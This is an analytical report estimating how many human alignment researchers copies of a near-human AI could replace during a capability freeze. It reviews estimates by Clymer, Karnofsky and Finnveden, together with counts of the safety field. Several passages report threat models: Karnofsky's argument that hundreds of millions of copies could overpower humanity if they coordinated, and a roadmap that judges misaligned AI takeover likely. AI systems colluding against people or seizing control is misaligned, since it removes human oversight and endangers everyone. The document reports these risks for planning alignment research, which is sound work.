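# How many alignment researchers a near-human AI could stand in for if its capability were frozen

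## What is being counted, and how many human researchers there are

Alignment research is technical work on making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. Researchers design training methods that shape a model's behaviour and study what happens inside neural networks. Many also look for ways to supervise systems whose output people cannot easily check. At most a few thousand people work on alignment full time, so several plans for making advanced AI safe rely on AI models to do most of the research.

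In one such plan, developers first build a near-automation model, an AI model that can do most, but not all, of a human researcher's tasks. They then begin a capability freeze, a period in which they train no more capable model but may run the existing one as much as their computing power allows. During the freeze, they run many copies of the model on alignment research, while people set the direction and check the results. How much the plan could achieve depends partly on how many human researchers the copies would be equivalent to.

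The philosopher Carlsmith (2025) argues in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* that working out how to build superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) safely may take a great deal of difficult work, and that human researchers are slow and scarce. If AI speeds up capabilities research while safety still depends on human labour, the humans will probably run out of time. Carlsmith's goal is an "alignment MVP", meaning AI labour that safely performs every cognitive task in alignment research at least as well as top human experts. The term goes back to the alignment researcher Jan Leike and borrows "minimum viable product" from business.

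The case for aiming at this first is that it should be no harder than building an aligned superintelligence directly, and would probably take less time. The indirect route may also be the only one that works. A near-automation model falls somewhat short of Carlsmith's bar, since people still have to do some of the tasks.

Freezing the AI's capability would give it time to do alignment research. Carlsmith doubts that the world will manage large amounts of restraint, such as a sustained global pause, and thinks that with less restraint, success depends heavily on whether AI can do this research safely. Even a good enough model might fall short if its developers gave the work too few months or too little computing power. The size of the AI workforce therefore matters, and published guesses about it vary widely. *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, an article from the career-advice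 non-profit 80,000 Hours, puts the number of copies of an AI engineer that could run at once anywhere between thousands and hundreds of millions.

### What a freeze fixes and what it leaves free

A freeze fixes the model's numerical weights, and so roughly how hard a problem a single copy can solve, but it doesn't limit the number of copies. Developers can keep buying chips and run the copies day and night. They can also improve the software that runs the model so that the same chips support more copies, which 80,000 Hours also identifies as a source of growth. The workforce could therefore grow several times over during a freeze without any copy becoming more capable.

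Ending training also frees the chips that would have trained the next model, though how many of them would go to alignment work is a separate question.

The definition of a freeze is less clear-cut than it sounds. Suppose a developer trains a smaller model that matches the frozen one and costs a tenth as much to run. The definition permits this because no model has become more capable, yet the same budget now supports a workforce ten times as large. Better tools and instructions for the frozen model raise a similar problem, since they can improve its results without new training. Anyone writing the rules of a real freeze would have to decide whether to allow both.

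### From tokens to researchers

Language models read and write text in tokens, each about three quarters of an English word. How many tokens a developer can process in a day depends on its inference budget, the computing power or money available for running a trained model. Analysts often state computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips (a common data-centre chip for AI) that would supply it.

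Getting from tokens to people takes one more quantity, tokens per research-hour: how many tokens a model uses to do what a human researcher does in one hour. The figure has to include everything the model reads and writes along the way, such as files, intermediate reasoning and failed attempts, as well as the finished product. With an eight-hour working day, the general formula is:

gross count = (tokens produced per day × share given to alignment) ÷ (tokens per research-hour × 8)

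As an example with invented numbers, suppose a developer's chips produce 100 billion tokens a day with the frozen model, and the developer gives 10% of them, or 10 billion, to alignment research. If the model uses 125,000 tokens to do an hour of a researcher's work, an eight-hour day takes 1 million tokens. Dividing 10 billion by 1 million gives a gross count of 10,000 researchers.

The result changes in proportion to each input, and every input is hard to estimate. If the model needs 1.25 million tokens for an hour's work, because it reasons at length or makes several attempts at each task, the same chips yield 1,000 researchers. 80,000 Hours' *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* attributes the wide range in estimates of AI workforces partly to the fact that nobody yet knows how much computing power each worker will need. The formula compares output over one day, but chips also run at weekends,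 so comparing by the week would add another 40%.

The gross count converts the AI's working time or token output into a number of human workers, assuming that each AI hour is as useful as a human hour. A researcher-equivalent is the amount of AI labour that produces as much research as one full-time human researcher. The net count is the number of researcher-equivalents left after discounts for duplicated work, scarce computing power for experiments, tasks that do not suit the model, and the time people spend checking results. Depending on the size of these discounts, a gross count of 10,000 could become a net count of 5,000 or 100.

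How well a task suits the copies depends a good deal on how their work can be judged. Carlsmith distinguishes research where the main question is whether a number went up from ordinary empirical science, where reviewers ask whether an experiment is sound and a hypothesis fits the data. Conceptual research is harder to judge than either, because reviewers must rely mostly on thinking it through. A task is outcome-gradable if a computer can score its success automatically. Capabilities research has many such tasks. Alignment research has some, along with a lot of ordinary empirical work and a conceptual part that Carlsmith expects to be the hardest to evaluate and therefore to automate. The formula gives equal weight to an hour of each kind of work.

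### Many copies or fast copies

The gross count also doesn't distinguish between having many workers and having fast ones. Parallel copies are instances of the same model working at the same time, while serial speed is how fast one copy works compared with a human.

If 1,000 parallel copies work at human speed around the clock, they put in 24,000 research-hours a day, as much as 3,000 people on eight-hour days. Ten copies working around the clock at 100 times human speed put in the same number of hours, so the gross count is again 3,000.

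Now suppose both groups get a problem that would take one person 2,000 hours, or about a working year. Each step depends on the result of the one before, so the slower copies cannot divide up the work. They take 83 days, however many of them there are, while a single fast copy takes 20 hours.

If the work consists of 1,000 unrelated problems of that size, both groups finish in 83 days. The fast group still has an advantage, because it completes its first ten problems on the first day and can use what it learned to choose the next ten. The slower group has no finished work to learn from until the end.

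Experiments take away part of that advantage. A test that involves training a small model for ten hours takes ten hours however fast the researcher works. If a human-speed copy has nothing else worth doing while it waits, it loses ten research-hours, while a copy at 100 times human speed loses 1,000. Fast copies are therefore likely to run short of experiment compute, the computing power used to train and test models rather than to run the AI researchers. Theoretical work, which needs few experiments, would gain most from speed. Work that consists of trying many separate variations would benefit about as much from more copies as from faster ones. If a claim that AI could supply "3,000 researchers" doesn't include their speed, readers can learn little from it about which kind of work would benefit.

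### How many people do the work now

The number of human researchers depends first on who counts as one. The word "aligned" has no settled meaning. 80,000 Hours lists six published definitions, dating from 2002 to 2022, and largely avoids the term for that reason. The meaning here is close to that of the researcher Paul Christiano, who calls an AI "intent aligned" if it is trying to do what its operator wants. Nobody seems to have counted the people who work on exactly that. The available headcounts cover "AI safety", which also includes testing models for dangerous abilities and protecting them from attack.

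The most detailed of these is *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), a post on the online forum LessWrong. It lists 70 organisations that do technical AI safety research and estimates the full-time equivalents at each, counting part-time work as a fraction of a full-time post. The estimates draw on team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published research, and the author describes the final figures as intuitive guesses. The 67 organisations active in 2025 had an estimated 604 full-time equivalents. The same author's 2022 estimate was about 300. A parallel list of organisations in policy, governance and advocacy adds about 500 people, bringing the total to roughly 1,100. The copies in the freeze proposal would be doing technical research, so the technical figure of about 600 is more relevant.

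An exponential curve fitted to the author's data shows technical staff growing 21% a year. This is probably somewhat low because the author, for simplicity, gave every organisation its present size in each year since its founding. Google DeepMind's 30 safety researchers, for example, appear in the data from 2010 onwards. This inflates the early years and flattens the curve. Growth from 300 to 604 in three years implies 26% a year, although some of that increase comes from a more complete list. A field growing 21% to 26% a year doubles in three to four years.

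Readers of the post mostly thought the total was too low. The list gives Anthropic 40 people, Google DeepMind 30 and OpenAI 15, but one commenter put DeepMind's safety team alone at more than 40. The author replied that the figures covered teams working full time on safety, and that many other employees who sometimes contribute could raise the effective number. Another commenter noticed that each new version of the data raised the figures for past years, and inferred that the true current total might be 50% to 100% higher, or 900 to 1,200 people. The author accepted the observation but attributed part of the revision to the change in method.

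The list also undercounts university researchers. About 15 academic groups account for about 130 of the 604, and only one of those groups is in China. The listed groups may also be larger than shown. A member of the Center for Human-Compatible AI, at Berkeley, estimated its technical staff at 18, but the list has 10. The list also omits professors who spend a third of the year on alignment and the rest on other machine learning.

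Other errors make the count too high. About 125 of the 604 work at organisations that the author files under model evaluations, AI security or forecasting, and several dozen more work at organisations that mainly train or host other researchers. A strict definition of alignment research would exclude a good part of both groups.

Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, a March Bloomberg column, gives a more recent rough estimate of how many people at the leading AI companies work on safety. According to *Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's short summary of the column, the total is about 373 full-time staff out of more than 11,000 at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%. OpenAI has roughly 200 of them and xAI two or three. The 2025 list left out xAI and had only 85 people at the other three companies. Replacing 85 with 373 would raise the technical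 total from 604 to about 890, close to the bottom of the commenter's range. But 373 may be too high. Mentat points out that the column doesn't define "safety", and the word can cover content moderation and policy staff as well as alignment researchers.

Counts in the thousands use an even broader definition. 80,000 Hours thinks the total of 1,100 is probably an undercount because it includes only organisations that present themselves as working on AI safety, and estimates that "a few thousand people" focus on the most important risks from advanced AI. In January 2023, *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?* (Hilton, 2023) raised the same organisation's estimate from 300 to about 400. Growing at 26% a year, 400 people would have become only about 800 by early 2026, so most of the difference must come from counting more kinds of people. The few thousand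 also include people who work on policy. If technical researchers make up a little over half, as in the 2025 analysis, a total of 3,000 people would include around 1,650 technical researchers.

Published papers provide a check that does not depend on a list of organisations. A language model used titles and abstracts to classify all 55,794 papers accepted between 2019 and 2026 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the three main machine-learning conferences. It labelled 9 papers as AI safety in 2019, 370 in 2024 and 744 in 2025. The 2026 count was already 999 before NeurIPS had taken place. Of the 954 safety papers from 2026 with full text available, only 150 had a link to a known safety organisation or funder. This suggests that a list of dedicated organisations would miss most of the people behind about five sixths of the safety papers at these conferences.

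Estimating the number of researchers from the number of papers requires a guess about how much labour each paper takes. At one person-year per paper, the 2026 total corresponds to about 1,000 full-time researchers, and at three person-years to about 3,000. Both the paper count and the conversion are rough. The safety label covers a good deal of work on jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) and on resistance to adversarial inputs, some of it only distantly related to alignment, but much research by the dedicated organisations never goes to a conference. AI control, the study of how to get useful work safely out of models that may be untrustworthy, is an active specialism at several of these organisations but accounts for 9 of the 2,328 safety papers in the period.

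No one appears to have published a full headcount for 2026. Raising the 2025 figure by 21% gives about 730 technical staff. The true increase could be larger, since 2,000 to 2,500 people were expected to complete AI safety research fellowships that year, several times the number of posts on the 2025 list. Many of these fellows are early in their careers, and not all stay in the field.

The low baseline for the human workforce is about 600, the number of full-time equivalents at known technical safety organisations in 2025. The high baseline is about 3,000, which includes academics, uncounted company staff and some people outside technical research. The high baseline is generous, and the adjustments to the low one suggest that a careful count of technical safety researchers would be nearer 1,000 than 3,000. Older comparisons used even smaller figures, such as the roughly 100 safety researchers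 in Clymer's 2022 estimate of how many copies could run. The hypothetical workforce of 10,000 would be about 17 times the low baseline or a little over three times the high one. The baselines differ by a factor of five, but the uncertainty about the copies is much larger, since a tenfold error in tokens per research-hour alone changes the answer by a factor of ten.

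## Clymer's 2022 estimate: running copies on the computers that trained the model

Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, made one of the earliest estimates of the size of such a workforce in *How large of an army could you make with the first 'human-level' AGIs?* (2022). Clymer was considering a similar plan to use copies of the first AI with human-level abilities. Clymer estimated that in 2050 the developer could run around a million copies, each working at 100 times human speed, on no more computing power than it had used to train the model.

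### Why the training computers can run so many copies

Analysts measure computation in FLOP, or floating-point operations, which are single additions or multiplications. A language model makes one pass through its network, called a forward pass, for each token it produces. Each pass takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, or weight.

During training, the model makes the same pass over every token of its training data. The computers then work backwards through the network to adjust the weights, which takes about twice as much computation as the first pass. Training on one token therefore takes about as much computation as producing three. OpenAI trained GPT-3, its 2020 language model, on 300 billion tokens, so the same computation could have produced about 900 billion.

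*What will GPT-2030 look like?* (Steinhardt, 2023) converts this into years of human thought. If people think at 380 words a minute, 900 billion tokens is about 3,400 years of thought, or 3,400 copies running at human speed for a year. GPT-3 could not have done a researcher's job, but the number of copies grows with the amount of training data. Steinhardt forecast 1.8 million years for a leading model in 2030, with a range of 400,000 to 10 million.

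Chips also run many copies more efficiently than one. *How fast can we perform a forward pass?* (Steinhardt, 2022) gives an example in which an Nvidia A100 chip takes 330 microseconds to fetch a small network's weights from memory and less than 2 microseconds to do the arithmetic for one input. If the chip processes 256 inputs together, it fetches the weights only once, and memory access takes 350 microseconds while arithmetic takes 400. Copies of a frozen model have the same weights, so a chip can fetch them once for many copies.

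In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, makes the same argument about reusing the training computers. He expects those computers to be able to run millions of instances of the model at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.

### The calculation

Clymer's formula is:

subjective years of work per day = training FLOP ÷ (training days × seconds in a year × FLOP per subjective second)

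A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much as a person does in one second. For text, that amount is about three or four words, according to *Grokking Bioanchors*, a 2022 guide by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI.

Suppose a developer uses 10³⁰ FLOP to train a model over 60 days, and each copy of the model needs 10¹⁷ FLOP per subjective second. The training computers can do about 1.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP a day, and a subjective year of one copy's work takes about 3.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The computers can therefore produce about 5,300 years of work a day, as much as 1.9 million copies running at human speed around the clock.

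The post mistakenly gives the compute needed for a subjective year as 3.17 × 10⁹ FLOP, which comes from dividing 10¹⁷ by the number of seconds in a year instead of multiplying. The correct figure is about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The formula in Clymer's notes multiplies correctly, so the error does not seem to have affected the results.

Most of the inputs come from *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020). TAI, or transformative AI, is AI with at least as much impact as the Industrial Revolution. Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system, using the human brain as a guide, and when a developer could afford it. To get the training FLOP for each year, Clymer multiplied forecasts of spending by forecasts of how much computation a dollar would buy. The year 2050 is Cotra's median date, and the 60 days of training are Clymer's own guess.

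The figure for FLOP per subjective second is also based on an estimate for the brain. In earlier work, summarised in Coefficient Giving's *New report on how much computational power it takes*, Carlsmith judged that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second was more likely than not enough to match the brain's performance, given the right software. Cotra centred the estimate for a transformative model on 10¹⁶, ten times the brain figure, to allow for how sophisticated AI designs seemed in 2020. Clymer used 10¹⁷, describing it as the mean of Cotra's distribution. A distribution that covers many powers of ten can have a mean well above its centre, which may explain the difference. With 10¹⁶, the example would give 53,000 years a day.

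Clymer assigns a standard deviation of one order of magnitude (a factor of ten) to the training FLOP, two to the FLOP per subjective second and half an order of magnitude to the training time. Together these imply an 80% interval reaching almost three orders of magnitude either side of the central estimate. The FLOP per subjective second account for about three quarters of the combined variance. Clymer describes the intervals as spanning 3 to 6 orders of magnitude, with the wider ones for later years. An interval of six orders of magnitude centered on 5,300 years of work a day would run from about 5 years to about 5 million.

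Clymer estimated that the roughly 100 human safety researchers produced about 0.2 years of research a day (100 divided by 365 is closer to 0.27). Even 5 years a day would be about 20 times as much, and about three times the output of 600 researchers, the low baseline for 2025. The comparison understates the copies' working time because they run around the clock. On the eight-hour day used for the gross count, the 1.9 million copies match about 5.8 million people.

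For 2050, a million copies at 100 times human speed would do about 270,000 years of work a day. With the other inputs unchanged, that implies a training run of about 5 × 10³¹ FLOP. Clymer also calculated a larger workforce, assuming developers spend 1% of US GDP on running copies.

### What an hour of work would cost

Clymer estimated that a human-level model running on the hardware of the time would cost about $3.13 per subjective hour. This covers only electricity, at $0.05 per kilowatt-hour. Electricity is most of the extra cost of running a copy for a developer that already owns the chips and has no other use for them. Any other developer would also have to count what the chips could earn elsewhere.

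The price implies about 63 kilowatt-hours of electricity for each hour of work, so the 1.9 million copies in the example would draw about 120 gigawatts. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* suggests that a network of data centres across the United States could have 2 to 45 gigawatts by 2030. The example therefore needs more efficient chips. Clymer projected that the energy efficiency of chips would keep doubling about every two years, which would cut the requirement to roughly 9 gigawatts by 2030.

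### How fast each copy would work

One of Clymer's two estimates of serial speed compares computer chips with the brain. Chips can do many operations at the same time, so a copy's speed is limited by the number that must happen one after another. Processor clock speeds levelled off around 2005 at about 5.5 gigahertz, which allows about 12 billion sequential FLOP per second. In the brain, a chemical signal takes at least half a millisecond to cross a synapse, so no more than about 2,000 neurons can fire in sequence in a second. If each firing is equivalent to 1 to 100 FLOP, the brain does 2,000 to 200,000 sequential FLOP per second, and a chip could run the same computation 60,000 to 6 million times faster. Clymer expected the real figure to be lower because chips also lose time moving data.

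The other method extrapolates from Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters that DeepMind introduced in 2022. Steinhardt had estimated that a cluster of A100 chips could complete one of its forward passes in 0.7 milliseconds, allowing for some of these delays. Clymer calculated that Chinchilla would then produce text about 1,050 times faster than a person typing 40 words a minute. A much larger model need not be much slower, because most of the added operations can run in parallel. Making Chinchilla 10,000 times larger would add only about 4,250 sequential operations to the original 19,000. Clymer tentatively settled on a speed at least 100 times that of a human.

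The Chinchilla comparison is the more useful of the two, but it measures the model against human typing, which is slower than thinking. Against Steinhardt's thinking rate of 380 words a minute, the advantage falls from 1,050 times to about 110, close to the figure Clymer chose. Clock speed is a poor guide to how quickly a language model produces text. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* points out that a typical model has to complete about 200 matrix multiplications in a row for each token. At 100 microseconds each, they take 20 milliseconds, which gives 50 tokens a second, or about six times the human thinking rate.

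Specialised hardware has since run models much faster. In *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think*, the writer Gwern cites a benchmark in which chips made by Cerebras ran a 70-billion-parameter model at 1,500 tokens a second. That is 0.67 milliseconds per token, almost exactly Steinhardt's estimate for a model of that size.

Clymer traded copies for speed one for one, so a million copies at 100 times human speed do the same work as 100 million at human speed. In practice, the faster copies may do less in total. Steinhardt calculated that making a model 100 times faster by splitting each calculation across more chips leaves the chips idle so often that total output falls to a tenth. If the chips reach full efficiency only at human speed, the 2050 workforce would be 100,000 fast copies instead of a million. The loss would be smaller if the chips are still efficient at higher speeds, as Steinhardt's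 figures for Chinchilla suggest.

### Karnofsky's several hundred million copies

Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, where Cotra also worked, reached a much larger number from the same argument. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), he estimated that the computing power used to train the first human-level AI could run several hundred million copies for about a year each. He meant the number as a warning, arguing that a population of that size could overpower humanity if its members worked together against people, even if none was more capable than a human.

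Karnofsky assumed a training run of 10³⁰ FLOP and a running cost of 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. Changing only the running cost gives the following results for the same training run:

| FLOP per subjective second | Basis | Total years of work | Years of work per day, if training took 60 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ | Karnofsky's assumption | about 320 million | 5.3 million |
| 10¹⁶ | Centre of Cotra's estimate | about 3.2 million | 53,000 |
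| 10¹⁷ | Clymer's assumption | about 320,000 | 5,300 |

The choice between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁷ therefore changes the answer a thousandfold. Clymer called this probably the most important number in the calculation and noted that Karnofsky's was lower. Karnofsky wanted inputs that would fit human-level AI arriving around 2036, earlier than Cotra's central forecast, and a model that needs less compute to run fits that date better. The post describes 10¹⁴ as about a tenth of Cotra's central estimate, which matches Cotra's figure for the brain, but it is a hundredth of Cotra's figure for a transformative model.

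### Which inputs have gone out of date

The 2050 estimate was already out of date, or nearly so, when Clymer wrote. Stein-Perlman (2022) reported in *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040* that Cotra's median had moved to 2040 by August 2022. In February 2026, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Alexander, 2026) put the main range of opinion between the late 2020s and the 2040s. Cotra's forecasts of spending and of the price of computation had held up well. The largest error was in algorithmic progress, which Cotra expected to make training about 30% more efficient each year, but the actual improvement was about 200% a year.

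If human-level AI arrives decades earlier, the developer will probably have trained it with far less than 5 × 10³¹ FLOP, and so will have fewer computers on which to run copies. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. Epoch AI expected that a single large data-centre campus could support training runs of 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030, and put the upper limit for a network across the United States at 2 × 10³⁰.

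Training also takes longer than Clymer assumed. In Epoch AI's podcast discussion *AI in 2040*, one speaker considers three to six months a reasonable training time for a leading model. Spreading the same computation over 90 to 180 days requires fewer chips, which would cut the example's output from 5,300 years of work a day to between 1,800 and 3,500.

Clymer's figure of 10¹⁷ FLOP per subjective second now looks much too high. A model that uses a trillion parameters for each token needs about 1.7 × 10¹³ FLOP per second to produce text at Steinhardt's thinking rate, roughly 6,000 times less. Alexander noted in early 2026 that AI models could already do tasks that take people hours. Finnveden's 2023 estimate counts tokens directly and so doesn't need a comparison with the brain, though Epoch AI's 2025 count of digital workers used that comparison again.

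These changes partly cancel out. With a training run of 10²⁸ FLOP over 120 days and Karnofsky's figure of 10¹⁴ FLOP per second for running one copy, Clymer's formula gives about 26,000 years of work a day, five times the result in the original example.

Research could still take more computation than this assumes. Clymer warned that the first human-level AI might get its ability from "amplification", which means running a weaker model many times on each problem, and that this could take a great deal of computation. Since about 2024, developers have made models more capable by letting them compute for longer before they answer. If an hour of research took 100 times as much computation as an hour of ordinary text, the 26,000 years a day would fall to 260.

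## Finnveden's 2023 estimate: 15,000 researchers for each month of lead

In May 2023, Lukas Finnveden, who worked at Open Philanthropy, published the estimate closest to the freeze proposal. He imagined a cautious group of AI developers that is some months ahead of its rivals. The group stops advancing capabilities and puts all its effort into alignment research until the rivals catch up. Finnveden calculated that each month of lead would be worth 15,000 human researchers working for 15 months. His footnote contains a mistake, and the same inputs give about 46,000 researchers.

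### Trading a lead for research time

The lead is the number of months the rivals need to reach the group's current level of technology. The group keeps its lead as long as nothing leaks and it advances as fast as the rivals will when they reach the same stage. In Finnveden's simple model, the group keeps up that pace until advancing further would carry a significant risk of AI takeover. It then stops completely, so a six-month lead allows a six-month freeze.

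The rivals' future pace matters because they may also use AI to speed up their research. If they are six months behind at their present pace and new AI tools double that pace, they will catch up in three months, and the freeze will be half as long. Finnveden expected a real group to slow down gradually and give up some of its lead as it did so.

The later AI2040 alignment roadmap, summarised in *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, also relies on using a lead in this way. It assumes that a responsible company leads by 1 to 12 months. The company would use most of the lead for a pause and keep some in reserve, so that the AIs that later take over the work can also proceed carefully. Even with the pause, the roadmap treats a takeover by misaligned AI as arguably the most likely outcome, because the company would have too little time and too few resources to make the work very safe.

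Recent measurements suggest that leads are closer to the middle of that range than to the top. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that open-weight models, which anyone can download, trailed closed ones in cyber capabilities by 6 to 7 months. The leading company's closest rivals probably trail it by less.

### How many tokens the group could produce

Finnveden estimated the supply of tokens in a companion post, *Before smart AI, there will be many mediocre or specialized AIs*. The group trains its model for a year on a quarter of the world's GPUs (graphics chips, which also do most AI computation) and TPUs (Google's own AI chips), then runs copies of it on the same chips. AI Impacts' *How much computing capacity exists in GPUs and TPUs in Q1 2023?* (2023) put the world total at about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP per second (range 1.4 × 10²¹ to 7.8 × 10²¹). A quarter of the central figure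 is about 10²¹ FLOP per second.

The calculation uses five other quantities:

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| p | parameters in the model | to be calculated |
| k | FLOP needed per parameter to process one token | 4 |
| m | training data points per parameter | 20 |
| H | tokens the model processes for each data point | 1 |
| N | length of training in seconds | 3 × 10⁷, about a year |

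In theory k is 2. Finnveden doubled it because chips typically reach only about half their rated speed. The value of m comes from DeepMind's work on Chinchilla, which found that a developer gets the most from a fixed amount of training computation by using about 20 tokens per parameter. H would be greater than 1 if the model had to complete a longer piece of work before receiving any feedback to learn from.

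Processing one token takes kp FLOP, and training on it takes three times as much, or 3kp. The model trains on mHp tokens in total, so the whole run takes 3kmHp² FLOP. The chips can supply 10²¹ × N, or 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP, in a year. Setting the two equal gives the size of the model:

p = √(10²¹ × N ÷ 3kmH) = √(3 × 10²⁸ ÷ 240) ≈ 1.1 × 10¹³

The group can therefore afford a model with about 11 trillion parameters, trained on about 220 trillion tokens. Once training ends, the chips need kp FLOP for each token they produce:

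tokens per second = 10²¹ ÷ (4 × 1.1 × 10¹³) ≈ 23 million

The post gives the parameter count in this last step as 1.6 × 10¹³, which would result in only about 16 million tokens a second. This is probably a misprint, since the post's result of 23 million matches the correct figure of 1.1 × 10¹³.

Finnveden calls the result a rough lower bound on what the world could run. The computation needed to train the model grows with the square of p, but the computation needed to run it grows only in proportion to p. If a capable enough model took a hundredth as much computation to train, it would have a tenth as many parameters, and the same chips would produce 230 million tokens a second. If it took more computation to train, the developer would need more chips to finish in a year and could then run copies on all of them.

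The result is not very sensitive to m or H, because the supply of tokens grows only with their square roots. Developers often use more than 20 tokens per parameter. Epoch AI's *Training tokens per parameter* lists 96 for Qwen2-72B, an open-weight model from 2024. *On AI Scaling* puts the best ratio for Llama 3 405B, Meta's largest model of that year, at 37. It suggests about 220 for a very sparse version, which would use only a small part of its network for each token. With a ratio of 220, Finnveden's chips would produce about 74 million tokens a second, roughly three times his figure.

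A quarter of the world's GPU capacity was probably too much to assume in 2023 because, as Finnveden noted, many GPUs had too little memory to run such a large model efficiently. By the end of 2025, single companies had about as much computing power as he assumed for the whole group. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, an H100 can do 1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so 10²¹ operations a second would take about 500,000 H100s. It would take about a million with 16-bit numbers, which the chip processes about half as fast.

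Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives median estimates of 1.74 million H100-equivalents for OpenAI in December 2025, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind and 1.19 million for Anthropic. These figures are only loosely comparable with the 2023 total, which mostly counts 32-bit operations. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports a world total of more than 15 million, so a quarter of the world's capacity would have been almost 4 million, more than any of the three had.

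### From tokens to researchers

Finnveden assumed that 100 tokens from the model would, on average, advance alignment as much as one second of a human researcher's work. At 23 million tokens a second, the chips would therefore do 230,000 seconds' worth of research every second.

He then supposed that the 100 tokens come from ten parallel streams of ten tokens each, so that ten copies together replace one researcher. The companion post suggests that a model could split into ten copies that pursue ten lines of thought, and then one copy could read all the results before splitting again. Reading adds little delay because a model can process a long text all at once, whereas it has to write its tokens one after another. But reading still takes computation, so frequent merging would use up some of the available computation.

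If each stream runs at 50 tokens a second, it produces its ten tokens in a fifth of a second, so the group works at five times human speed. It also runs 24 hours a day while a person works eight, which triples its output. In one calendar month, each group of ten copies does 15 months of a researcher's work.

The figure of 50 tokens a second was a guess about future models. The best published speed for PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, was about 34 tokens a second, and GPT-4 typically delivered 20 or fewer. Finnveden expected larger models to be slower and better hardware to offset some of the slowdown. A later review of the post noted that 100 tokens a second had become common for leading models.

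At a higher speed of 100 tokens a second, each group would do 30 months of work in a month, but the same supply of tokens would support only half as many groups, so the total amount of work would stay about the same.

### Checking the footnote

A group of ten streams, each running at 50 tokens a second, uses 500 tokens a second. Dividing 23 million tokens a second by 500 gives 46,000 groups, each equivalent to one fast researcher. The companion post converts the 23 million tokens into about 500,000 streams of 50 tokens a second, which at ten streams per researcher gives roughly 50,000 researchers.

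Finnveden's 15,000 comes from dividing 230,000 by 15. The 230,000 is the number of people who would have to work around the clock at human speed to match the copies. The 15, however, already includes the factor of three for an eight-hour day. He could have left the working day out of both numbers or included it in both, and either way the answer is 46,000:

- Without the adjustment: 230,000 ÷ 5 = 46,000
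- With the adjustment: 690,000 ÷ 15 = 46,000

The problem is hard to see because the footnote labels an intermediate result, 6 × 10¹¹, as "tokens per second", when it is really the number of seconds of research the copies do in a 30-day month. A person who works eight hours a day works 864,000 seconds in those 30 days. Dividing 6 × 10¹¹ by 864,000 gives about 690,000 researcher-months, where a researcher-month is one person's full-time work for a month. Dividing by all 2.6 million seconds in the month instead gives 230,000, the number the published result is based on.

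The published figures therefore imply about 225,000 researcher-months for each month of lead (15,000 × 15), while the corrected ones imply 690,000 (46,000 × 15). The second number is also the gross count, which assumes the group gives all its tokens to alignment. The low baseline of 600 human researchers would need about 31 years to do 225,000 researcher-months of work and 96 years to do 690,000. The high baseline of 3,000 would need about 6 and 19 years.

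With a six-month lead, the totals rise to 1.35 million and 4.1 million researcher-months. A longer lead also leaves time for more work that has to be done in sequence. A group that does 15 months of sequential work each month would need almost two and a half months to solve a problem that takes one person three years, so a one-month lead would be too short however many chips the developers had.

Finnveden also considered a model trained with 1,000 times as much computation, over four months instead of twelve. It would have about 32 times as many parameters (the square root of 1,000) and train on about 32 times as many tokens. Training in a third of the time triples the number of tokens the chips must process each second. The extra tokens and shorter training time together increase the supply about 100 times, raising the published estimate from 15,000 researchers to 1.5 million and the corrected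 one from 46,000 to 4.6 million.

This case needs 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP per second, which is 750 times the world's estimated capacity in early 2023 and about 100 times the total that The Decoder reported in January 2026, even counting 8-bit operations. Epoch AI found that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. If the total stock grew at that rate, it would take about five years to grow a hundredfold, and the cautious group would then need all of it. The calculation assumes that the much larger model still runs at 50 tokens a second.

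Running the model at lower numerical precision or training a smaller model to imitate it would produce more tokens on the same chips, which may enlarge the workforce. In a separate model of the pause, Finnveden found that the group could get 10 to 1,000 times as many research hours if it kept making its AIs more productive without making them more dangerous.

### If research takes ten tokens a second, or a thousand

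Finnveden said he had more or less made up the figure of 100 tokens and would welcome a better analysis. Measurements of how many tokens models use on real tasks came later. The table shows the effect of making the figure ten times larger or smaller. Each researcher works at the same speed in every case, so the number of parallel streams changes with the number of tokens.

| Tokens per researcher-second | Streams per researcher | Researchers, by the published method | Researchers, corrected | Researcher-months per month of lead, corrected |
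|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 150,000 | 460,000 | 6.9 million |
| 100 | 10 | 15,000 | 46,000 | 690,000 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 1,500 | 4,600 | 69,000 |

The last row assumes that a hundred streams can usefully share one person's work. If only ten can, each group would work at half human speed. There would again be 46,000 groups, each doing only 1.5 months of work in a month. The total would still be 69,000 researcher-months, but spread over many slow researchers.

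The companion post gives a reason to expect that matching one second of a researcher's time would take a fairly high number of tokens. If one token were enough, 23 million tokens a second would far exceed the output of all human AI researchers. AI would therefore be doing more AI research than people do before its tokens became that valuable. The first models to do so would work by thinking at great length, dividing work into small pieces, and generating many possible solutions to choose from.

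Finnveden acknowledged that this reasoning assumes more tokens can make up for a lack of ability. If they can't, the conversion from tokens to researchers is invalid. A model that never has the right idea will not replace a researcher, however fast it generates tokens, and people will do most of the research until better models arrive. The gains from letting models compute for longer suggest that more tokens can make up for a lack of ability in at least some tasks.

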